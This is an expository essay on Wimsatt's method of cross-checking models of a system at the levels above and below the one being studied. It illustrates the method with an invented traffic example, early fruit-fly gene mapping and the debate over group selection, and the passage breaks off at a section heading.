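# Multi-level reductionistic modelling: explaining a system from several levels and checking where the models disagree

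## What the method is and which errors it corrects

Multi-level reductionistic modelling is a method for checking scientific explanations of complex systems. A researcher models one process at three levels: the focal level, where the phenomenon to be explained first appears; the level of its parts; and the level of the larger whole that contains it. The researcher then asks whether the assumptions behind the focal model make sense at the other two levels. *Reductionism and its heuristics* (2006), by the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt, defines the method in one sentence, in the nineteenth of its twenty entries on the heuristics of reductionist science. A heuristic is a problem-solving procedure that takes little effort and often works, but fails in systematic, partly predictable ways. A reductionist, in Wimsatt's sense, explains what a whole does by studying its parts and how they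 interact.

In an invented example, a single-lane road into a town jams every weekday morning. A traffic engineer counts 2,400 cars arriving between 7.30 and 8.30 and finds that the lane lets through 1,800 an hour, so the queue should hold 600 cars by 8.30. Arrivals then drop to 900 an hour, so the queue should shrink by 900 an hour and vanish at 9.10, which it does. The engineer concludes that a second lane, which would raise capacity to 3,600 cars an hour, would end the jam. The arithmetic is correct and the model correctly predicts when the queue clears, but the conclusion also depends on how drivers behave on the road and how other people in the town choose to travel each morning, which the model leaves out.

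### Levels and perspectives

A level of organisation is a layer of parts and wholes at which a system shows its own regularities. The usual levels in biology run from atoms and molecules through cells, organs and organisms to ecosystems and the biosphere (*Levels of Organization in Biology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018).

*The Ontology of Complex Systems* (Wimsatt, 1994) describes a level as a family of things of roughly comparable size that interact mainly with one another and whose regularities are more or less complete among themselves. Something can therefore have parts without forming a level. Two neighbouring cars make a bigger object than one car, but no regularity holds of pairs of cars as such. Wimsatt makes the same point about cell division. An organism can be described as the product of repeated doubling, but after the embryo's first few divisions the powers of two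 no longer correspond to anything in how the organism works. He pictures levels as peaks on a graph of regularity against size. The peaks get lower and broader towards the middle of the scale, where people and ecosystems sit, because larger things can interact in more ways, which creates more exceptions to any rule.

Most changes among the parts make no difference to the whole. If a blue car replaces a red one, the queue stays the same length. Wimsatt calls this dynamical autonomy and derives it from two facts. First, the parts have far more distinguishable arrangements than the whole has distinguishable states, so many arrangements must correspond to each state. Second, the states of the whole last while the parts keep changing, which would be impossible unless most small changes left the state as it was. Dynamical autonomy lets people study queues without studying the colour of the cars,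 but it also means that a model at the focal level can succeed for years with a false account of the parts.

A perspective is a way of studying a system through one set of variables and tools. Anatomy, physiology and genetics are all perspectives on the same organism. Each perspective has problems that its users can solve without outside information, and on Wimsatt's account those users also recognise that their variables do not describe everything. The engineer studies the road from one perspective, using flow and capacity, and someone measuring noise studies it from another. Levels are a special kind of perspective, whose objects nest inside one another as parts and wholes, with nothing cutting across. Cars nest inside a queue, and the queue nests inside the town's traffic. A noise map does not nest inside any of these, so the noise perspective is not one of the levels.

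### Reduction without "nothing but"

Inter-level reduction explains what a whole does by how its parts are arranged and interact. Many people take "reduction" to mean the stronger claim that the whole is nothing but its parts, so that in a queue of cars, for example, only the cars really exist.

Wimsatt works out the conditions a property would have to meet for that claim to hold. The property would have to stay the same however one divided the system into parts, and also when one rearranged the parts, regrouped them or swapped them for equivalents. It would also have to grow and shrink in step as one added or removed parts. He calls such properties aggregative. Mass is aggregative, since the cars in the queue have the same total weight in any order. The delay isn't, because a tractor holds up everybody if it is at the front of a single lane but nobody if it is at the back. Almost all the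 properties that scientists want explained are like the delay, in that much of the explanation lies in how the parts are organised. That organisation belongs to the whole, so an explanation that relies on it can hardly do away with the whole.

Wimsatt traces the idea that reduction gets rid of things to a confusion with another activity, which he calls successional reduction. In successional reduction, scientists compare an older and a newer theory of the same things, as when they show that special relativity approaches Newton's mechanics at speeds far below that of light. If they cannot connect the theories in this way, they may discard the older one along with its objects, as they did with phlogiston, the substance that burning was once supposed to release. Chemists at the time described both phlogiston and its replacement, oxygen, in bulk terms, and the atomic account came later, so phlogiston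 is not a case of a lower level eliminating a higher one, although people often cite it as one. A failed inter-level reduction has the opposite effect, because traffic engineers need the concept of a queue even more if nobody can derive how a queue behaves from how drivers behave.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) distinguishes three doctrines called reductionism: that each living system consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions, that research works best at the lowest possible level, and that knowledge about higher levels reduces to knowledge about lower ones. None of these straightforwardly entails another. Wimsatt accepts the first, granting that a whole consists entirely of its parts. He is concerned about the second when researchers follow it exclusively.

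### Why reductionists simplify the surroundings first

Wimsatt argues in three steps that reductionist work has a built-in bias. First, a researcher chooses a system to analyse, which splits the world W into that system S and its environment E. He writes this as {W → [S, E]}. Second, any real system is too complex to study in full, so the researcher has to leave out properties, simplify relationships and decide which variables to control. Herbert Simon, the theorist of decision-making, called this limit bounded rationality. Third, a reductionist wants to understand the system through its parts and their interactions, so a researcher with limited time will describe the inside of S in detail and simplify E first and most severely.

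Wimsatt illustrates the asymmetry by imagining a reductionist who starts by assuming that the system is uniform and constant, which would leave no parts to study. Yet many reductionists start by assuming the same thing about the environment. The engineer, for example, assumed that 2,400 cars would arrive each morning both before and after the new lane opened.

The data do not reliably correct such assumptions, because the bias also shapes the data, as several other entries in Wimsatt's catalogue describe. Reductionists tend not to record environmental variables. A traffic counter on a road, for example, misses the cars that stayed away. They hold the environment constant during experiments, so the system appears not to depend on it, though nobody has tested whether it does. When a model fails, they blame its description of the system's internal parts and add detail there. They also look inside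 a system for the mechanism behind whatever it does. The forum post *Reductionist research strategies and their biases*, which annotates an earlier version of Wimsatt's list, illustrates this with attempts to model circadian rhythms, the body's daily cycles, without modelling the cycles in the environment.

A heuristic can also mislead because it replaces the original problem with a related one that is easier to solve. For example, an engineer who is asked why a road jams may calculate how a queue grows when 2,400 cars arrive in an hour, then report having explained the jam. Wimsatt thinks most reductionist successes within a narrow boundary come about this way. He does not object as long as everyone notices the substitution.

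He calls the biases "inevitable consequences" of the methodology, which seems a little stronger than his argument supports. The third step describes how people with certain interests will spend their effort, but a careful reductionist can choose to spend it differently. The argument also explains much less about why researchers neglect the levels below the system than about why they neglect what lies outside it. A town planner neglects a lower level, for example, by treating each road as a pipe of fixed capacity and never thinking about drivers.

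### Blindness to other levels

Two other entries in the catalogue help with that second kind of neglect. One is extra-perspectival blindness, the assumption that a perspective that has explained much about a system can explain everything about it. Wimsatt remarks that not every problem in biology is a problem of genetics, and not every problem in psychology is a problem of behaviour, but a research programme's success can make it look that way to the people working in it. On his account, a perspective includes the recognition that its variables are incomplete, and extra-perspectival blindness occurs when its users forget this.

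Wimsatt calls the other entry entificational anchoring, the habit of referring every description and process to entities at one favoured level. These entities are usually conspicuous and easy to identify. Social scientists may favour individual people, and some Darwinians favour genes. The habit can become a research plan in which one describes a single level completely and expects the answers for other levels to follow, as in Wimsatt's example of the human genome project.

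Together, the two habits produce what he calls extra-level blindness. Suppose the town builds the second lane and the counters then show 3,300 cars in the peak hour. An engineer with both habits will look for the explanation in the traffic stream, believing that all traffic facts are facts about streams and that stream models have always worked. The engineer may suspect that the counters count cars twice when they change lanes. The model's variables can't express the hypothesis that the extra cars might come from decisions people across the town make at home.

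Wimsatt offers multi-level modelling as a remedy for this combined error, but it does not correct extra-perspectival blindness in general. Someone who has modelled traffic flow among drivers, on the road and across the town has still not asked about noise or accidents. Wimsatt also notes that both habits can push a researcher towards wholes as easily as towards parts, which is a good reason to model both higher and lower levels.

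### The cross-check as a procedure

Under Wimsatt's definition, the researcher builds each of the three models with reductionist heuristics, so each will oversimplify the environment of its system. The researcher can still check the models against one another because this bias depends on where the system's boundary lies, and each model puts the boundary in a different place. Someone modelling the road treats the number of arriving cars as part of the surroundings and fixes it, whereas someone modelling the town treats it as an internal variable and has to work it out.

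Wimsatt only defines the method, in one sentence, but its steps are easy to work out for the road. The first step is to state each model and its assumptions. The model one level down describes drivers and the gaps they leave. On the single lane, one car passes every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour. On two lanes, drivers also change lanes, which makes the cars behind them brake and stretches the average gap to 2.4 seconds, so each lane carries 1,500 cars an hour. The model one level up describes households choosing routes and departure times. Some drivers now avoid the jam by using back streets or leaving home at seven, and 900 of them would return to the main road at the usual hour if the delay disappeared.

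The second step is to find something that two of the models both describe, because otherwise they cannot conflict.

| Model | Peak-hour arrivals after widening | Cars that two lanes pass in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers (a level down) | no claim | 3,000 |
| Road (focal level) | 2,400 | 3,600 |
| Town (a level up) | 3,300 | no claim |

Comparing the entries shows two mismatches, where the models cannot both be right. The next step is to trace each mismatch to an assumption. The engineer got 3,600 by assuming that a second lane behaves like the first, and 2,400 by assuming that demand stays constant whatever anyone builds. Either error alone would be harmless, because two lanes that pass 3,000 cars can handle 2,400 arrivals, and two lanes that pass 3,600 can handle 3,300. But when 3,300 cars arrive at a road that passes 3,000, 300 are still queuing at half past eight. An engineer who checked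 only the level below, or only the level above, would have found one error, judged it harmless and built the lane.

A mismatch shows that at least one model is wrong, but not which one. The town model may overestimate the number of drivers waiting to come back, and only a count on the back streets at seven in the morning would settle that. The model of the parts shouldn't be trusted by default either, because it is prone to its own errors. One is the functional localisation fallacy, which is to infer that a part's function is whatever the system stops doing when the part is removed. Another is to average over parts that behave differently. *Beyond Reduction and Emergence* (Rice, 2024) cites work on interacting cells in which each cell's response depended on its immediate surroundings, and averaging over the whole population hid the differences. Similarly, a 2.4-second average could hide one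 junction where the gap is four seconds.

The next step is to revise the model, which usually means changing more than a number. In the corrected road model, arrivals depend on the delay, because some of the returning drivers will go back to the side streets as the queue of 300 builds up again. The engineer therefore has to solve for demand and delay together.

Then the researcher draws the system boundary somewhere else and repeats the analysis. Wimsatt suggests that reformulating a problem for different boundaries and comparing the results may be one of the most fruitful ways to detect bias. In the road example, all three models assume that everybody has to reach the town in the same hour. Once the researcher includes the schools and offices in the system, the morning peak also needs explaining, and moving a school's opening time might change it. Under the original boundary, the models'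 agreement about the peak was pseudo-robustness, which is agreement that looks independent but comes from a shared assumption. Independent agreement is much stronger evidence, because if two checks each go wrong one time in five and their errors are unconnected, both go wrong together only one time in twenty-five.

Wimsatt usually prescribes going one level up and one level down, though not as a fixed rule. In a paper that builds on the biologist Richard Levins's classification of systems, he describes a "multi-level reductionistic analysis" with two reference levels. The bottom one is the lowest level at which an explanation must mention specific parts. To explain why a gene's effect can depend on its position, a biologist has to describe the operon, a cluster of genes under common control, but can leave out the electron orbitals that make the controlling molecule stick. The top one sets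 the system's boundary wide enough to include every relevant part of the mechanism. In the road example, the bottom level would be drivers' reactions and the top would be the town's working day. Requiring these two levels corrects Wimsatt's own earlier view, which counted an account as reductionist if it gave a mechanism at any level. He contrasts this kind of analysis with "apocalyptic reductionism", which leaves out the dynamics of the levels in between and the fact that their stability makes much of the lower-level detail irrelevant.

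A researcher using this method has to assume that "a level up" refers to something definite, but sometimes it doesn't. Wimsatt asks whether memory is a property of molecules, neural circuits, whole brains, people brought up in a society, or institutions, and leaves the question open. He thinks that systems with enough connections across their parts no longer have neat levels and are instead what he calls causal thickets. Some philosophers doubt that levels exist in nature at all. Researchers can still compare models of a causal thicket, but their choice of which models to compare is already a disputed hypothesis about the system.

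### Marr's three levels

People who study minds and computers often use "level" in another sense, which comes from the vision scientist David Marr. He proposed describing an information-processing system by what it computes, the algorithm it uses, and the hardware that runs the algorithm.

A traffic light, for example, has the task of dividing green time between two streets so that people wait as little as possible. Its algorithm might be to compare the two queues every minute and give the longer one ten extra seconds. Its hardware is a cabinet with a chip, plus sensors under the tarmac. These are three descriptions of one controller at the same scale. A car is part of a queue, but the algorithm is not part of the task, and the chip is not part of the algorithm. Wimsatt therefore agrees with the philosopher Ron McClamrock that Marr's levels are levels of analysis, or kinds of functional perspective,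 and that philosophers of psychology are wrong to treat them as levels of composition. The hardware alone contains several levels of composition, from the cabinet down to the atoms in the chip.

Marr's levels can also be checked against each other, but the check differs from one between parts and wholes. A check between parts and wholes tests whether the parts, arranged as they are, would produce what the model of the whole predicts. Checking between Marr's levels tests whether the proposed algorithm would accomplish the task and whether the hardware could run it. For example, if the sensors reach only the first ten cars, the cabinet cannot be following a rule that depends on the sixtieth car, even if that rule predicts the lights well on an ordinary morning.

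### Comparing models and joining them

Biologists now often work at several levels. O'Malley, Brigandt and colleagues describe multilevel research strategies in microbial ecology, systems biology, protein research and developmental biology. But much of this modelling is meant to connect the levels to make predictions, rather than to compare models with each other to find their errors.

Rice proposes defining multiscale modelling as the study of a phenomenon that depends on features at several scales of space or time, with the aim of capturing the relations between those features. Separate models for separate scales do not qualify on their own. A multiscale simulation of the road would calculate the gaps between drivers, pass the resulting capacity to a model of the queue, pass the delay to a model of households, and feed the new arrivals back to the start. This handles the feedback between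 delay and demand better than any comparison on paper. But it would not reveal the conflict between 2,400 and 3,300 arrivals, because the queue model would use the household model's output as its input, leaving no independent estimate to compare it with.

One of Rice's own cases is an exception to this contrast. Schymanski and colleagues (2015) studied how vegetation responds to rising carbon dioxide. They linked a model of soil water to one of root uptake, and that to one of water balance and gas exchange in leaves. The model assumes vegetation maximises its net carbon profit, the carbon it gains by photosynthesis minus the carbon it spends on upkeep. To model the medium term, the researchers held slow-changing properties fixed, such as the rooting depth of perennial plants, and let only the faster ones adapt. They then let everything adapt over thirty simulated years. The results differed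 in drainage, transpiration and the plants' strategies for using water, so conclusions from the medium-term results would have misled anyone interested in the long term.

That comes close to Wimsatt's advice to redraw the boundary and compare, except that the boundary is in time rather than space. The test is narrower than his because both sets of results came from the same linked submodels, which treat the soil as a simple block and the canopy as two big leaves that never overlap. If either simplification is wrong, the error is in both sets of results, so comparing them could not reveal it.

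## Genes on chromosomes: breeding data against the microscope

Between about 1911 and 1934, geneticists working on fruit flies had two largely independent accounts of heredity. One came from breeding. They crossed flies that differed in eye colour or wing shape, counted the offspring of each kind, and inferred from the ratios how parents pass on genes, hereditary factors that nobody could see. The other came from cytology, the study of cells under the microscope, which showed chromosomes as stained threads that pair up and separate as cells divide. Breeders described whole flies and their families, while cytologists described parts of single cells. A mistake in counting flies could not affect a drawing of a chromosome, so researchers could check each account against the other in a way that is not possible with linked submodels.

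### What follows if genes sit on chromosomes

Gregor Mendel inferred from his pea crosses that hereditary factors stay distinct, come in pairs, and separate so that each egg or sperm gets one of the pair. By 1902 cytologists knew the same three things about chromosomes. Sturtevant's *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in Drosophila* (1913) credits Walter Sutton with first pointing out the parallel that year, shortly after Theodor Boveri had mentioned a possible connection. The hypothesis named after them states that the factors sit on the chromosomes.

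Three matches seem like thin support, but Wimsatt argues that biologists could have known only those three at the start, out of ten listed by the historian and philosopher of science Lindley Darden. The other seven include predictions from chromosomes to breeding results and from breeding results to chromosomes. A fly has many more heritable characters than chromosomes, so many factors must share a chromosome, and factors that share one should be inherited together. That contradicts Mendel's rule that different characters combine at random. *Sex-linked Inheritance in Drosophila* (Morgan and Bridges, 1916) reports that more than a hundred fly characters fall into four groups whose members tend to be inherited together, which matches the fly's four pairs of chromosomes. An example of a prediction from breeding results to chromosomes is that, because characters from different groups combine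 at random, the chromosomes a fly got from its mother and its father must also mix at random when it makes eggs or sperm.

These predictions rest on Leibniz's law, the principle that if two things are identical, any property of one is a property of the other. Wimsatt (1981) turns the law into a research method in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*. If descriptions at two levels refer to the same thing, any mismatch between them must be resolved by a new hypothesis at one level or the other.

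The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued in 1966, about minds and brains, that observed correspondences are the only evidence for an identity. The same correspondences would fit a theory on which two different things merely run in parallel, so choosing the identity is a matter of preferring simple theories. Wimsatt replies that scientists propose identities early, when they have few correspondences, because they can use an identity to work out where to look for more. If two things merely run in parallel, ten known matches give no reason to expect an eleventh. This reply explains well why the hypothesis was useful, but it answers Kim's worry about evidence less well, since a believer in parallels could accept each new match after somebody else had found it.

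Strictly, a gene is located on a chromosome rather than identical with it, so the two share fewer properties than they would if they were identical. Whatever happens to the piece of chromosome where a gene is located also happens to the gene. But as Wimsatt notes, Morgan had to warn readers in 1915 that a gene's place on the chromosome has nothing to do with where on the fly's body its effect appears.

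### Bridges's exceptional flies

A female fly has two X chromosomes, and a male has an X and a Y. A son gets his only X from his mother, so he shows any recessive trait it carries (one that a normal copy of the gene would hide). Morgan and Bridges describe a cross between a mother with vermilion eyes, a recessive trait, and a normal red-eyed father. The sons should all have vermilion eyes and the daughters red ones. Very rarely, a fly had the other eye color. The Scientist's *Picturing Inheritance, 1916* gives the rate for daughters as about one in 1,600.

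Calvin Bridges, a student in Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory at Columbia University, attributed the exceptions to non-disjunction, a failure of the mother's two X chromosomes to separate, which leaves an egg with both or neither. An egg with two X chromosomes fertilised by a Y-bearing sperm produces an XXY daughter with her mother's eye colour. An egg with none fertilised by an X-bearing sperm produces a son with no Y and his father's eye colour. All such sons were sterile.

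An XXY daughter has three sex chromosomes to divide between two cells, so she should produce exceptions much more often than her mother did. About 4 per cent of her offspring were exceptions, more than sixty times her mother's rate. This rate could arise if both X's went to one cell and the Y to the other in 8 divisions out of 100. If she has vermilion eyes and her mate has red ones, the offspring would then be as follows.

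| Her eggs, per 100 | Fertilised by X-bearing sperm | Fertilised by Y-bearing sperm |
|---|---|---|
| 46 with X | XX daughter, red | XY son, vermilion |
| 46 with XY | XXY daughter, red | XYY son, vermilion |
| 4 with XX | XXX, usually dies | XXY daughter, vermilion (exception) |
| 4 with Y | XY son, red (exception) | YY, dies |

With equal numbers of the two kinds of sperm, four of the hundred die and four of the remaining 96 are exceptions. That agreement is not a test, because the 8 was chosen to produce it, but the rest of the table can be tested. Half of the red-eyed daughters should be XXY, although they look ordinary, and should have exceptional offspring at the higher rate. The exceptional sons should be fertile, because this time they have a Y.

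Bridges examined the chromosomes and found that the exceptional daughters were XXY. According to Morgan and Bridges, he also found XXY females among the other offspring in the right classes and proportions, and extensive breeding tests supported the rest of the scheme.

According to the biographical entry *Bridges, Calvin Blackman*, Bridges published an account of the exceptions in 1913 but had no satisfactory scheme until he studied the chromosomes. Seeing XXY flies therefore helped him form the hypothesis, rather than just confirming one he had already drawn from the breeding data. This makes the later proportions a better test of the hypothesis than the first XXY fly was.

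Ganetzky and Hawley (2015), in *The Centenary of GENETICS*, treat the work as proof that chromosomes contain the genetic material. The exceptions could prove this because they separated things that normally go together. In ordinary flies, the X chromosome, the sex-linked traits and the fly's sex all follow one pattern, so the traits and the X could each be following sex independently. An exceptional daughter develops from an egg fertilised by a Y-bearing sperm, which normally produces a son. She has both X's from her mother and shows all her mother's sex-linked traits. The genes went with the X chromosomes even when the chromosomes were misdirected. If the two were inherited through separate, parallel processes, both processes would have had to go wrong in the same way in the same egg.

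A fly's sex depends on the number of X's relative to the other chromosomes. Morgan and Bridges had concluded from the same flies that two X's make a female and one makes a male, since males with no Y, one Y or two looked alike. But every fly they compared had the normal two sets of the other chromosomes, so their experiments could not have shown that the relative number mattered. In 1921 Bridges described flies with three sets, in which two X's produced an intermediate between male and female.

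### From percentages to a map

Genes on the same chromosome are not always inherited together. If a female has two mutant genes on one X chromosome and normal copies on the other, most of her sons show both mutant traits or neither, but some show only one. Morgan explained these sons by crossing-over, in which paired chromosomes exchange corresponding pieces. Alfred Sturtevant, another of his students, realised that the frequency of these exchanges could measure the distance between two genes. The further apart the genes are, the more places there are between them where an exchange can happen.

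The distance between two genes, in map units, is the percentage of offspring that are recombinant, meaning that they have a new combination of traits. Morgan and Bridges illustrate this with genes for yellow bodies, white eyes and bifid wings. White and bifid recombine in about 5 per cent of offspring, yellow and white in 1 per cent, and yellow and bifid in 6 per cent. Putting yellow at 0, white at 1 and bifid at 6 fits all three figures. The third figure makes the map testable, because two distances alone would not show whether the genes lie along a line.

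Counting flies introduces its own errors. If the recombinants are flies with two mutations, and such flies tend to die young, the measured distance between the genes is too short. Morgan and Bridges therefore ran each cross in two forms, so that the weak flies were recombinants in one and non-recombinants in the other, and the errors roughly cancelled. Wimsatt points out that temperature while the eggs form also changes the rate of crossing-over, so the same two genes can seem closer together or further apart in different experiments.

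### Why the distances do not add up

Over longer stretches, the distances no longer add up. The short intervals between eosin (an eye colour) and bar (an eye shape) sum to 56 units, but a direct cross between the two gives somewhat less than 50 per cent recombination. Either the genes do not lie along a line or recombination does not measure distance directly.

The accepted explanation is the double crossover. If two exchanges happen between a pair of genes, the segment between the exchanges changes places, but the two genes stay with their original partners. Recombination between the genes is therefore visible only when the number of exchanges is odd.

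In 1919 J. B. S. Haldane worked out how large the effect should be if exchanges fall independently and at random. Let d be the average number of exchanges between two genes, so that d = 0.1 corresponds to 10 map units. The chance of k exchanges is then e^(−d)d^k/k!. Adding the chances of all even numbers and subtracting those of all odd numbers leaves e^(−2d). Since even and odd chances together make 1, the chance of an odd number, which is the recombination frequency r, must be:

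r = ½(1 − e^(−2d))

Three genes, A, B and C, lie in a row with d = 0.1 between neighbours. Each neighbouring pair recombines with frequency 0.091, and the two frequencies add up to 0.181. For A and C, which are d = 0.2 apart, the formula gives only 0.165. The difference of 0.016 comes from offspring with recombination in both intervals. They make up 0.091², or about 0.008, of all offspring, and the sum counts them twice, while the direct comparison of A with C does not count them.

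As the map distance d grows, the recombination fraction r approaches one half, the value for genes on different chromosomes. When Morgan crossed flies with white eyes and rudimentary wings in 1910, the two genes seemed to combine freely because they lie 54 units apart, even though they are on the same chromosome.

The mismatch thus exposed the assumption that every exchange leaves a visible trace. In his correction, Haldane assumed that one exchange does not affect the chance of another. For eosin and bar, at d = 0.56, his formula gives 34 per cent, well below the figure Morgan and Bridges report. In flies, an exchange makes a second one nearby less likely, which Hermann Muller named interference in 1916. Double crossovers are therefore rarer than Haldane's formula implies, and over short distances they almost never occur.

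### Castle's alternative

William Castle, a geneticist at Harvard, preferred to drop the assumption that genes lie in a line. In a series of papers in 1919, including *Are Genes Linear or Non-Linear in Arrangement?*, he disputed the Morgan group's map. He treated the observed percentages as straight-line distances and arranged the genes in three dimensions. With distances of 9.1, 9.1 and 16.5, for example, genes A, B and C form a flat triangle, with B a little under 4 units off the line between A and C. The longest distance is less than the sum of the other two because any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third.

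Castle could say that he used the data as they stood, while his opponents corrected theirs by assuming exchanges that had left no trace. But placing eight genes in space, as his model did, takes eighteen adjustable numbers, while placing them along a line takes seven. A model with eighteen can fit errors in the data as if they were facts about the chromosome.

Morgan, Sturtevant and Bridges (1920), in *The evidence for the linear order of the genes*, replied that they had built the map from distances too short for any double crossovers to appear. Their argument is strong because it needs no correction for double crossovers and works even on Castle's terms. If yellow is 1 unit from white, white is 5 from bifid, and yellow is 6 from bifid, the two shorter distances add up to the longest, so the three genes fit on a line. This does not show that the line is straight, but the genes would still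 form a chain if it bent.

Castle nevertheless maintained that they had failed to prove their case for exactly these three genes. Small errors in the distances may have helped him. If the distances came out as 1.1, 5.3 and 6.3, the two shorter ones would add up to 6.4, only 0.1 more than the longest, yet white would sit 0.4 units away from the line through the other two genes.

Some discrepancies were much larger. Morgan and Bridges list 334 recombinants among 28,018 flies (1.2 per cent) for yellow and white, 277 among 16,300 (1.7 per cent) for white and a gene called abnormal abdomen, and 299 among 15,314 (2.0 per cent) for yellow and abnormal abdomen. The first two percentages add up to 2.9, and the gap from 2.0 is too big to be due to chance. Double crossovers would explain at most 0.04 percentage points of it. Castle's reading would put white a full unit off the line. The trait itself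 is a likelier cause, because flies with the abnormal gene look abnormal in moist, fresh cultures and normal in dry, old ones. Morgan and Bridges therefore considered it of little use for mapping. A mismatch between distances can come from the chromosome or from the condition of the food in the bottle, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

Under the microscope, chromosomes are threads, which fits a linear arrangement of genes better than a solid cluster. Cytologists had also seen paired chromosomes twist around each other in at least some species. Morgan and Bridges suggested that breaks at the crossing points could produce an exchange, but admitted that the breeding data did not show how this happened. Direct evidence came in 1931, when Harriet Creighton and Barbara McClintock in maize, and Curt Stern in flies, used chromosomes with visible irregularities at both ends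 and found that recombinant offspring had physically recombined chromosomes. The dispute with Castle had been argued mainly from breeding data, which already included short intervals and direct counts of double crossovers.

### The same order, different distances

Geneticists still had to match the line of genes with places on a visible chromosome. From 1929 Theodosius Dobzhansky, who worked in Morgan's group, did this with translocations, in which a piece of one chromosome breaks off and attaches to another. X-rays produce them in large numbers. If part of the long third chromosome attaches to the tiny fourth, breeding shows which genes have moved, because they are now inherited with the genes of the fourth. Under the microscope, the fourth is measurably longer. Each translocation therefore locates one break both in the order of the genes and on the visible chromosome.

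The two maps agreed on the order of the genes. This is impressive because even six genes can lie along a line in 360 different orders, and the methods had little in common that could have led both to the same wrong order. But the maps disagreed on the distances between genes. Genes near the point where the chromosome attaches to the fibres that pull it during cell division are close together on the linkage map but spread over a long stretch of the visible chromosome.

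Theophilus Painter obtained much finer maps in 1933 and 1934 from the salivary glands of fly larvae. Each chromosome there consists of a thousand or more copies lying side by side, which makes it thick enough to show a detailed pattern of dark bands. He could identify a displaced piece by its bands and compare the position of the break with the breeding results. The genes were again in the same order on both maps, but the relative distances between them differed.

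If the linkage map and the cytological map describe the same object, Leibniz's law requires an explanation for why their spacing differs. Crossing-over is rare near the chromosome's attachment point, so a long stretch there contributes few map units. The mistake was to assume that crossing-over is equally likely in all stretches of the same length. Sturtevant recognized this possibility in 1913, when he warned that his distances might not represent the genes' actual spacing. But he could not test it by breeding alone, because the percentages would be the same whether two genes were physically close or lay farther apart in a region where crossing-over was rare.

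The physical maps also needed interpreting. The region around the attachment point takes up a large part of the chromosome in ordinary dividing cells, but it almost disappears in Painter's giant chromosomes because salivary gland cells hardly copy it. Anyone who took the giant chromosomes as the true scale would have underestimated the size of this region.

Geneticists can now compare recombination with distances counted in DNA bases. Comeron, Ratnappan and Bailin (2012), in *The Many Landscapes of Recombination in Drosophila melanogaster*, examined the products of 5,860 egg-forming divisions and located 106,964 recombination events, some to within 2,000 bases. The total includes crossovers and short copying events that leave the flanking genes in place. Crossover rates varied sharply between stretches of 100,000 bases, with hot and cold spots even far from the centromere. A geneticist who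 places a gene within one map unit may therefore have to search a short stretch of DNA or a very long one, depending on where the unit lies on the chromosome.

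## Group selection: many models, one shared assumption

Group selection is natural selection among groups rather than among the individuals inside them. Since the 1960s biologists have argued about whether a trait can spread because groups that have it do better, even if it harms the individuals that carry it. By the late 1970s a dozen mathematical models had given nearly the same answer, that this could happen but only in conditions too special to matter much in nature. The models agreed largely because they shared the same mistakes, unlike the two methods in the fruit-fly work, which had separate sources of error, so their agreement on the order of the genes was good evidence for that order.

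### How a costly trait could spread

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* defines altruistic traits as those that reduce an individual's fitness (roughly, its number of offspring) while increasing another's. These traits pose a puzzle, which Sterelny describes in *Return of the group*. Selfish animals do better than altruists within a mixed group, because they get help without giving any, but a group of altruists would easily out-compete a group of selfish animals.

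An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Each animal has 1 + 2p offspring, where p is the proportion of altruists in its group, except that altruists have 0.2 fewer.

| | Altruists | Their offspring | Selfish | Their offspring | Altruists' share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80 | 192 | 20 | 52 | 78.7% |
| Group 2 | 20 | 24 | 80 | 112 | 17.6% |
| Both | 100 | 216 | 100 | 164 | 56.8% |

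Altruists lose ground in each group, yet their overall share rises from 50 to 56.8 per cent, because the group with more of them had far more offspring. In the early 1970s George Price found a way to split such a change into two parts, and Wade (1985), in *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*, extended it to groups that exchange migrants:

change in frequency = average change within groups + covariance between group fitness and group frequency

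The average gives more weight to groups with more offspring. The covariance is positive if groups with more altruists also have more offspring. In the example, the average is −1.7 percentage points and the covariance is +8.5.

The gain disappears if the groups dissolve. Suppose all 380 offspring mix and then split at random into two new groups. Both groups start with about 56.8 per cent altruists, so the covariance is close to zero. The altruists' share drops to 54.4 per cent in the next generation and keeps falling. Altruism can therefore last only if something keeps the groups different.

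In 1962 the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards proposed that many animals limit their own numbers through social behaviour, and that this behaviour evolved because populations without it exhausted their food and died out. David Lack replied that reproductive restraint can benefit the individual that shows it, so group selection isn't needed to explain it. In 1966 George Williams turned this kind of reasoning into a rule that biologists should assume the simplest form of natural selection unless the evidence clearly shows it is not enough. Goodnight (2005) points out in *Multilevel selection* that under this rule biologists never explain a trait by group selection if a lower-level explanation is possible.

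### Wade's flour beetles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* notes that much of the debate took place through mathematical models, and that the biologist Michael Wade was one of the exceptions. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), Wade kept flour beetles in separate populations and selected whole populations every 37 days. In one treatment, the populations with the most adults founded the next set, and in another, those with the fewest did. In a control series, Wade did not select among populations, so any evolution had to come from selection among individuals within each population.

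The controls shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50. The selected populations responded within three or four generations and sometimes differed from the controls by more than 200 per cent. If a control had 50 adults, a population 200 per cent larger would have 150, still fewer than at the start. Selection for large populations may therefore have worked partly by limiting the decline.

Egg-eating explains why selection among individuals would make a population smaller. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* reports that population size in these beetles evolves through larvae that eat eggs, a behaviour with a genetic basis. Eating an egg feeds the larva but leaves the population with one fewer beetle. Inbreeding could also have lowered the numbers in closed laboratory populations, but it would have done so in both the high treatment and the controls. The difference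 between the high treatment and the controls shows that selection among groups worked against a trend within groups. Wimsatt describes the effect as strong enough to overwhelm opposing individual selection across a wide range of conditions.

The experiment shows that populations can differ in heritable ways and that selection among them can change a trait quickly, but not that such selection happens in nature as it did in Wade's laboratory. Wade decided which populations would reproduce and when, and he kept them apart until then. Bashey and Lively (2009) count this control as an advantage of artificial selection, because the experimenter defines a group's fitness exactly and measures the evolutionary response, which field methods cannot establish. But a sceptic could accept all of Wade's figures and still say that wild beetles seldom live like this. The models had never ruled out group selection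 under extreme conditions, which an experimenter can create.

### What twelve models had in common

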